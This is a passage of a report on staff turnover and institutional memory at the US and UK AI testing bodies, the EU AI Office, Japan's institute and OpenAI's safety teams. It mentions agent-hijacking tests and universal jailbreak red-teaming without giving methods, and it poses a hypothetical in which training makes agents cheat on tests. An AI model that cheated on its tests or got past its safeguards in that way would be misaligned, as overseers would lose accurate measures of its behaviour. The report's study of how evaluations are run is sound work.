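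The centre also has partners abroad who know its methods. In November 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it founded an international network of government testing bodies. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the network has ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, and has published shared practices for automated tests. If the centre lost its own specialists in automated testing, it could at least ask the other members how they run their tests.

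### Lost expertise, political direction or a small budget

Political direction best explains why the centre stopped publishing reports. Publication stopped a week after the executive order and six weeks before Fall's resignation, while the centre was still testing models. Mass resignations would more likely have reduced the number or quality of tests first, and a shortage of money would not have affected only publication.

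The reports from July also show that the centre still had considerable expertise. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it used its own private tests, including a simulated office in which attackers try to hijack an AI agent through emails, calendar entries and documents. It also used software that automatically searches for attacks suited to each model. Testers reproduced some of the developer's results to check that they had set the model up correctly.

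UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared three days after Fall resigned and only a week after Moonshot released the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The assessment is weaker evidence about the American centre because the British institute shared the work and the two bodies did not say who did which part. It was also narrow, basing its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

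That set was the browser test from the GLM-5.2 assessment, and it shows why continuity among testers matters. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in its own assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment. A different setting or a new set of runs could explain the small gap. Someone who worked on both assessments could probably identify the cause in a minute, but a newcomer might spend days looking for it, or wrongly treat the two scores as comparable.

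Lost expertise may have become more important since the summer. Staff have left the centre, and because of secrecy the public has no reports that would show whether its tests became slower or less thorough in the autumn. NIST could partly answer this question by updating its figure of 40 completed evaluations, or by telling Congress privately how many the centre finishes each quarter and how long each takes.

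The centre's budget explains its small scale better than it explains any sudden change. Its appropriation, plus half of a two-year loan of the same size, gives it far less than the $84 million a year that IFP estimates it would need, at a minimum, for the tasks in the Action Plan. This shortage existed before June, so it cannot by itself explain why public reports stopped then. It does make departures more damaging, because a centre that can barely pay for one specialist in a subject has no backup. Political decisions can worsen this problem if they make replacements harder to recruit.

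### The move towards the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary, carried by CNA, a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal.

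The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current employees, told it that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports said the White House was taking more control, but they differed on whether anyone would formally change jobs. Neither report named the officials involved, and the centre remained part of NIST.

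Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should set such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objected to treating AI model safety mainly as a national security matter, arguing that this favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The halt in June gives these fears some support, since Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who ordered it.

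Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The episode over Anthropic's export controls supports this view, because the centre had tested the model but had little say in the decision. Officials with regular access to the White House might have made its results harder to ignore. The two views are compatible, since the centre could gain influence over decisions and still lose the freedom to publish results that embarrass the people making them.

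Because the centre is so small, it could also lose some of its transactive memory if three senior officials were moved and no longer worked with the testers every day, even though all three would still work for the government.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre's duties into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argues that a legal footing would make the centre harder to sweep aside and could help it attract staff. Its duties would then not depend on who holds a particular post, though a law could not guarantee that a director stays or that officials take the centre's results into account.

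The White House arrangement depended on two particular officials, and by 20 November one of them, Cairncross, was preparing to leave, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Davies could not serve as acting director while she awaited Senate confirmation, so the post went temporarily to Jay Clayton, as MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November. Clayton was already director of national intelligence and head of the president's new Super Intelligence Force. If the plan reported in October still stood, the centre's senior officials would answer to acting heads at both NIST and the White House, each of whom had other jobs.

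## The UK institute and the European and Japanese bodies

The UK institute changed its director twice between August 2025 and August 2026, but its former leaders remained accessible, unlike those of the US centre. The founding director took a job that included oversight of the institute, and his successor returned to an intelligence agency. The man who became director in 2026 had helped set up the institute.

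### Three directors in a year

Oliver Ilott, the institute's founder, ran it until August 2025, when he became interim director general for AI in its parent department, DSIT. DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists two responsibilities for the post, AI opportunities and the institute. The next director could therefore ask Ilott why he had agreed to a particular testing arrangement, and Ilott now had the rank to defend the institute's budget. But a director may hesitate to abandon an old method if their boss introduced it.

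Adam Beaumont succeeded Ilott, probably in September 2025. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and had worked in government since 2007. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the institute confirmed the change only after a journalist asked about it, and predicted that he would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. He also had to get to know a science secretary and an AI minister who had both just taken office.

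Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security", but he stayed for only about 11 months, all as interim director. An interim director can run a testing programme well, but will find it harder to make a developer a promise that somebody must keep in two years' time. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and the institute can probably still consult him there.

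Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had long advised the government on AI, then became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* credits him with a key role in establishing the institute. He knew what its founders had intended, but presumably less about how the tests had changed since.

Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, could help with that. UKTN describes him as joining the institute from elsewhere in government, but he had worked there from the start. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. He was later deputy director of its research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. By November 2026 the institute was describing de Zoete and Burnikell together as its "Directors". If they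 do share the leadership, the institute would still have an experienced head after either one left.

The change of director may have disrupted the institute's dealings with Parliament. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete that nobody had confirmed the request until September, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. A request that arrives in a director's last weeks can easily go unanswered. But the delay may have had other causes, since Parliament does not sit for most of August and the government was breaking up the institute's parent department at the time.

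That reorganisation also kept Ilott close to the institute. In July 2026 the government created an AI Taskforce to run its AI strategy and put it in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In its press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the government said that responsibility for the institute would move to the same office. Ilott became the taskforce's senior official in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The government did not say in the press release whether the institute would report to the taskforce, so Ilott may no longer oversee it.

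### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI until 2023, when she became the institute's chief technology officer. She helped build its technical research. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made her his AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. She divided her time between Downing Street and the institute.

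Having one person in both jobs had advantages. If testers found that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, Leung could tell the prime minister directly and answer technical questions that most officials could not. She could also tell the testers what he needed to know. A separate adviser would have depended on the institute for explanations, and the institute would have had to convince them that its findings mattered.

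But the arrangement took up much of her time. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her in September 2026, he mentioned her work on the institute and two projects that don't involve testing models, an AI agreement with Ukraine and the government's AI Growth Zones. The arrangement also created a potential conflict of interest, because an adviser helping ministers attract AI investment might find it awkward to bring them a test result that embarrasses an investor. Nothing public suggests that this affected the institute's findings.

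The biggest risk was that one event could leave both jobs vacant, and that happened after 13 months. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back from both at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. It said the prime minister would get a new AI adviser "in due course", but did not say whether anyone would replace her as chief technology officer.

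Leung stayed on at the institute as vice-chair, became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Her former colleagues can still ask her why they chose a certain test or whom to call at OpenAI. But an adviser with three roles is a poor substitute for a manager who attends the weekly meetings, and colleagues have to recognise that they need her advice before they can ask for it.

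Her year as a part-time technology chief may have made the handover easier, since her colleagues must have got used to making some decisions without her.

### Who leads the technical work

The institute's most senior scientists seem to have stayed. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute named Ian Hogarth as its chair, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Neither the August nor the September announcement named a replacement for any of them, so all three probably still held those posts that autumn.

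| Role | June 2026 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Hogarth (no change announced) |
| Vice-chair | None listed | Jade Leung |
| Director | Adam Beaumont, interim | Henry de Zoete |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung, part-time | No successor in the September announcement |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Irving (no change announced) |
| Research director | Chris Summerfield | Summerfield (no change announced) |
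| Nate Burnikell's role | Deputy director, research unit | Chief strategy officer |

The institute can be slow to update its website, so the site is not conclusive evidence of who holds a post. At the end of November, it still placed the institute in DSIT, four months after the government announced the move.

Hogarth's long service is particularly useful because he can tell a new director what a company's executives promised in person, although as chair he doesn't run evaluations. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* records that he agreed to chair the original taskforce in 2023. He has since worked with three prime ministers and all three directors.

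It is less clear who now makes the technical decisions Leung used to make. Irving and Summerfield are the obvious candidates, since between them they have led research teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Burnikell had also moved out of the research unit less than two months before Leung stepped back. The institute still employs Burnikell and can consult Leung, but testers who used to take a problem to one of them may now need to take it to someone else. Until they know whom to ask, part of the institute's transactive memory is out of date.

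### Did the work hold steady?

The AI Security Institute published a great deal after Ilott's promotion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) came out in December, about three months after Beaumont arrived. The report drew on two years of tests, so most of the work dated from Ilott's time. Its list of more than 40 contributors includes Leung, Burnikell, Irving and Summerfield, but neither director. Research on this scale did not need the same director throughout, although it might have suffered if several of the technical leaders had left together.

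Some of the UK institute's results depended on institutional memory. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported the institute's finding that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. To compare the two years, staff had to know which tasks the earlier models had attempted and under what conditions.

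Losing skilled staff could also distort the institute's measurements. Its red-teamers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one. The institute took this as evidence that safeguards had improved roughly 40-fold. But if its best red-teamers had resigned between the two measurements, their less skilled replacements would also have taken longer, and the safeguards would have looked better than they were.

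There is no sign that this happened. In May 2026 the institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute could check whether its testers' skill had changed between such measurements by asking a new team to attack an old model and comparing its time with the original team's.

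The AI Security Institute (AISI) also continued to produce work through the summer of 2026. Besides its tests of Anthropic's Mythos, it published a benchmark in June that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, covering speech and text in five languages. It also signed new partnerships with Australia and Germany. By October it had compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones, and found that two recent Chinese models were as capable in cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

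The best evidence of continuity is a measurement that the institute repeated. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to under five months, and it later found that the strongest new models were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Someone who remembers the 2025 settings, such as the limit on computing power, is still valuable for checking that these estimates are comparable.

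These publications show no sign that either change of director reduced the institute's capacity, but they are an incomplete measure. Much of the institute's work stays private, and reports can appear months after the tests they describe. The pause in its highest-risk cyber evaluations could also have reduced its output around August 2026, whoever was in charge. It is too early to judge the effect of Leung's departure, because projects she helped plan could easily keep the institute busy into 2027.

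### When American models stopped arriving

In August 2026 Narayan called Britain's pre-release access to models "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said only the United States had anything similar. A few weeks later the institute lost some of that access, for reasons unrelated to its staff.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and that it had given American testers access. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. At about the same time, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC. The institute had the same testers and director in both cases, so the difference must have come from the companies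 or the American government.

The dispute widened on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies to hold back new models for an American review first. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a Telegraph report on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute may have lacked some models for a longer or shorter period. It had not received Mythos 5.1 three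 weeks before Politico's report, and ministers did not say when each developer resumed sharing.

Politicians rather than testers seem to have got the access restored. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan gave some of the credit to a summit with King Charles, where ministers could talk to technology executives.

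Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 while Leung still held both jobs, although the government announced her departure the day before Politico's report, which could make it seem connected to the dispute. Her direct link to the prime minister had not protected the institute from decisions made in California and Washington. Her departure could have made the dispute harder to resolve if companies were used to dealing with her, but nothing public suggests that it did.

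If the institute lost access for a long time, it could eventually struggle to hire and keep specialists, because it would have less to offer them in place of industry pay. Those who stayed would lose practice at elicitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset. When a reporter asked how durable the new arrangement was, Narayan replied that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

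### The letter of November 2026

Within four months of de Zoete's appointment, the institute had produced one of its most influential documents, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It described the risk that AI companies would use AI to build ever more powerful models with little human involvement. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November and quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day.

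The letter's main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. De Zoete and Burnikell said they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

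According to a summary in Inc. Russia, a business publication, the letter drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. At Anthropic, for example, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher managed AI agents whose daily output was equivalent to almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that much of this evidence came from the developers' own assessments. They also said that progress might slow for lack of computing power or new training data.

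The letter is better evidence of the institute's influence than of its testing capacity. A small group could have written it from the companies' figures and the institute's earlier results, even if many of the institute's testers had left. But someone had to judge which of those figures to trust, and Burnikell had seen the institute's research develop since 2023. Entirely new leaders would have found that judgement harder, and might have deserved less weight when they told the prime minister that the situation had changed.

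The letter also points to a limit on what the institute can learn from pre-deployment evaluations. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. To learn about those models, the institute needs to know what is happening inside the companies, which depends heavily on personal contacts and trust.

The government's response has given the staff more work. 10 Downing Street said that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and AI companies. The people who test models are often the best placed to write standards for monitoring them. If Leung's technical duties are still spread among Irving, Summerfield and others, the new work will fall on people who already have less time.

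### The EU AI Office and fixed-term contracts

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and began work in 2024. Unlike the UK institute, it enforces legislation. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models and can require information from them that the UK institute can only request. It therefore loses less when an official with good contacts at a developer resigns, but it depends more on officials who remember how it has interpreted the law, because companies will expect it to treat similar cases alike.

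When the European Commission set up the AI Office, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technical experts, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Only some of them would be able to test a model, so having about as many staff as the UK institute would not necessarily give the office the same testing capacity.

The Commission has recruited many of the office's technology specialists as contract agents. EU staff rules generally limit this kind of employment to six years at one institution, and applicants normally have to be EU citizens. Unlike the UK institute's nationality rule, the citizenship requirement excludes many experienced people, because the field is concentrated in the United States and Britain.

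A six-year limit is generous, since many specialists would leave sooner anyway. But if the office hires most of its specialists in its first few years, those who stay will reach the limit at around the same time. If it recruited 60 over 18 months and none resigned, then six years later it would lose all 60 over 18 months, or about 40 a year. If it spread the same hiring over six years, it would lose ten a year. The office will know the dates in advance, so it will have time to train successors or move people to permanent posts.

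Slow recruitment can leave a gap in expertise even when nobody resigns, and turnover figures do not show it. The office's design included a lead scientific adviser to oversee the quality of its model evaluations. The Commission advertised the job in late 2024 and was still looking for someone in mid-2025, shortly before the AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect. During such a vacancy, other officials have to make the adviser's scientific choices, and a late appointee inherits those choices without having heard the arguments.

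### Japan's institute and planned rotation

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and based it at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute relies on staff on temporary loan from other ministries and agencies. It had only a few dozen people in its early years, so it lost a noticeable share of its experience each time someone returned to their home ministry.

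Japanese ministries traditionally move officials to a new post every two or three years. The table shows how such a policy would affect a testing body, assuming that arrivals are spread evenly, everyone stays for exactly the planned period and each newcomer needs six months to become fully useful.

| Length of stay | Staff replaced each year | Staff with less than a year's service | Share of each stay spent fully useful |
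|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 years | 33% | 33% | 83% |
| 6 years | 17% | 17% | 92% |

With two-year stays, half the staff would always be in their first year, and the people leaving would always be the most experienced. If knowledge grows steadily with length of service, each person leaving would know twice as much as the average colleague. Ordinary resignations are less concentrated among experienced staff, since some people resign soon after joining.

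Planned rotation has advantages over an unexpected resignation. Managers know the departure date from the start, so they can have someone else learn the work first. The secondee returns to a home ministry instead of leaving for a rival that pays more, and the ministry has little reason to stop them answering questions afterwards. This makes it easier to keep knowledge that can be written down or explained in a phone call. It helps much less with elicitation, because a tester may have only just become good at the work when the secondment ends.

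Rotation also spreads knowledge through government. An official who returns to a ministry after two years at the institute knows what its tests can show and whom to ask about them. If the ministry later considers using an AI system in a hospital or power station, it can get advice much faster than a ministry with no such contact. Rotation may therefore increase knowledge in the rest of the Japanese government even though the institute itself retains less.

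Beaumont's time at the UK institute was like a secondment, since he came from GCHQ and returned within a year. The institute coped partly because its chief scientist, research director and head of evaluation teams all stayed throughout. If a testing body rotates its technical leaders as well, and ministries recall several of them at around the same time, the newcomers may have nobody to learn from.

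## OpenAI: repeated changes of safety leadership

OpenAI has often changed the leaders of its safety work since 2024, and has usually reorganised or closed their teams at the same time. It made several of these changes without a public announcement. But most successors already worked at the company, and some people who left safety posts took other jobs there, so OpenAI kept more knowledge than a list of departures would suggest.

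| Line of work | Leaders | What happened to the work | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI closed the team and gave its work to others | Mia Glaese oversees research and safety |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry, late 2023 to July 2024; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, to about March 2025; Dylan Scandinaro, February to about July 2026 | Spread among several teams in 2025, then divided by subject in 2026 | Subject leaders report to Saachi Jain |
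| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng, to November 2024; Johannes Heidecke, to July 2026; Saachi Jain since then | Continued, but merged with research in July 2026 | Jain, under Glaese |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage, to October 2024 | Other teams absorbed it | Closed |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam, September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams | Closed; Achiam left in July 2026 |

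### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people act as people intend. It closed the team within a year, according to 莊's Taiwanese news report *OpenAI再失一名元老！*. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left in May 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, followed in August. In about three months OpenAI lost three people who could have explained why its researchers chose some approaches and dropped others.

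Other teams took over the research topics, but OpenAI no longer had a programme with a single goal, a deadline and a promise of computing power. That promise had caused trouble before anyone resigned. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, business and politics, cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power. Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

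A shortage of computing power can both reduce a team's output and drive its leaders to resign. So if OpenAI produced less alignment research after May 2024, that alone would not show that losing Sutskever and Leike caused the decline.

### Preparedness

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI told staff in July 2024 it had moved him to another research role. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If that anonymous account is right, the team lost influence as well as experience when he left.

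Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan ran daily operations. Around March 2025 Candela gave up the post to become, in his words, an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of its safety framework, which it published in April. So he had helped put some of his knowledge in writing before he moved, and colleagues could still ask him about the rest.

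OpenAI did not replace Candela at first. It divided the work among several teams and put governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal. By mid-April 2025, Agarwal had been at the company for five years and in charge of the committee for about two months. The committee's leadership rotates every year, which a spokesperson said would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. If OpenAI kept to the schedule, a new chair took over around February 2026, the same month a new head of Preparedness arrived.

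OpenAI had advertised the post in December 2025. Rogelberg's article about the vacancy named Madry as the previous head and left out Candela, which shows how easily outsiders lose track of changes a company does not announce. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned applicants that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately", so he evidently did not expect a long handover.

Dylan Scandinaro, who got the job, had spent nine months at Anthropic and, before that, more than two years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. He knew how two other developers worked, but he had no outgoing head to learn from because Candela had left the post almost a year earlier. Madry left the company in May, three months after Scandinaro arrived.

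In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added the company's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cyber. They disagree largely about whether people who cover separate subjects under one manager are still a team. Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

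Between the end of 2023 and July 2026, three people each led Preparedness for roughly six to nine months, and for another ten months the post appears to have been empty. None of the three had time to see how their early decisions worked out over several generations of models.

Even so, the evaluations continued. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest rating for cyber capability, which none of its earlier models had received. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). This is good evidence that, soon after the reported break-up, the company could still test for dangerous cyber abilities and act on the results. It is weaker evidence about biological testing, which may depend on different people.

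### Safety Systems

Leadership was steadier at Safety Systems, whose work under Johannes Heidecke included alignment, training models with written rules and evaluating dangerous capabilities. Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head in 2024. Jain, who had already led safety teams there, replaced him when he left in July 2026. Unlike Scandinaro, both successors already knew the company's models and staff when they took over.

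OpenAI appointed Jain as interim head while it looked for a permanent one, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). By mid-August a spokesperson was calling her just "our head of safety". OpenAI does not appear to have named anyone else by December, so she may have the job permanently.

People much less senior than her held some of the company's institutional memory. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He left after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, and published an essay in October 2026 criticising the company's culture. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

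A successor can copy the structure of Robinson's reports and look up their results, but will find it harder to learn which claims the testers had doubts about or what an early draft said before colleagues corrected it. Robinson argued that AI companies need the redundancy of nuclear power plants, where one human error cannot cause a disaster. The same principle applies to the staff who check launch reports against the underlying tests.

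### Policy and mission teams

OpenAI has also closed teams that dealt with broader questions. Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He was its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, and other departments absorbed it. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

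A month earlier, Altman had announced a team called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that in early 2026, less than a year and a half after the team was created, OpenAI moved the team's seven staff to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

According to the Chinese business report *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), Achiam no longer had the right to review new products before launch. OpenAI said the team's former members still did similar work. Both accounts could be true, because staff can continue their research after their old team has lost its say in decisions.

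Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026. He had joined as an intern in 2017, so he could remember why the company had made promises that most of its current staff know only from documents. He said he had no particular reason for leaving, had been considering it for a long time and could pursue safe AGI from outside. OpenAI had not announced a successor when he gave notice.

In August OpenAI also lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, which would mean this speciality had a truck factor of one.

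### How many people left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and only about 16 were left. This loss of about 47% is usually rounded to half.

Kokotajlo based the estimate on his own knowledge of his colleagues and gave it four months after he left. It depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety, since many other employees worked on problems such as misuse of current products. It also tracks a particular group of people, so it does not show how many replacements OpenAI had hired. OpenAI publicly responded to its critics that summer by saying it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. It does not appear to have published its own count.

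The 2025 field count put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15, close to Kokotajlo's figure of 16. But the two figures are based on different definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and people were "sort of individually giving up". The departures could still have had a common cause, since he linked them to the company's growing focus on products. If so, backups on the same team would have given OpenAI limited protection.

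The committee meant to oversee this work also lost experienced people. OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board on critical decisions. The original members included five technical leaders: Madry, Weng, Schulman, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar roles, according to Obsolete. Schulman and Weng had left the company, and Madry had changed jobs within it.

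Altman had also left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member, had become its chair in September 2024. The committee could still consult its records and question Madry, but if a disputed launch came up again, few of the technical people who had taken part in the first discussion would be present.

Senior people outside OpenAI's safety teams were also leaving in 2026. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists departures from product development, video generation, business software, marketing and sales. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced her exit after eight months. Some executives had personal reasons, including illness. High turnover among safety leaders may therefore partly reflect high turnover among senior staff across OpenAI.

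### The merger of safety and research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was placing its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who would become vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

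There is a good argument for integrating safety work with research, because a safety team that sees a model only at the end of development arrives after its colleagues have made many of the choices that matter. The objection, as Tom's Guide explains it, is that a separate team can counterbalance people whose job is to make models more capable. Someone who works for the head of research may find it harder to tell that person to delay a launch.

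The merger could also cause OpenAI to retain some knowledge and lose other knowledge. Suppose a safety researcher learns that a certain kind of training makes agents more likely to cheat in tests. If she works alongside the engineers who train the next model, she can warn them before they start. Several engineers will then know about the problem, so OpenAI will lose less if she resigns.

Suppose the biology lead agrees to launch a model with a weaker filter and regrets it a month later. The cyber lead then receives a similar request. If they are on the same team, they will probably have talked about the first decision, but if they are on different teams, the cyber lead may repeat the mistake. Embedding gives more people some safety knowledge, but it can break up the group whose members compared cases and knew who had handled the last one.

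Separate teams did not guarantee good institutional memory either. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it had been hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise and who was responsible. This is a single anonymous account of the company long before the 2026 merger. If it is typical, OpenAI's transactive memory was already poor, and a single manager could improve it by making clear who does what.

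A manager would need time to do that. Stan points out that this was OpenAI's second time in less than two years placing safety under a research leader. The earlier reorganisation evidently did not solve the coordination problem, although the faster pace of work may have made it harder to solve. Staff also have to relearn whom to ask after each reorganisation.

The new structure also creates some key-person dependence. Apart from the Safety Advisory Group, Jain and Glaese are best placed to notice when a decision about biology conflicts with one about cybersecurity. If both left at once, the subject leaders would still know their own fields, but OpenAI might struggle to compare risks across them.

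### Outside assessors and three dismissals

Since November 2026 OpenAI has also been adding checks by outside organizations. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people for four months. That is almost a third of Apollo's staff in the 2025 field count, so the arrangement draws on the same small pool of experts.

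Outside assessors could preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when an OpenAI manager leaves. They can see unreleased models, source code and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo plans to publish two reports, but it cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The reports may therefore leave out some reasoning that staff never wrote down.

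Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. A four-month visit is also too short to replace a permanent team. The next model's assessors will remember what OpenAI said about this one only if the company invites the same people back.

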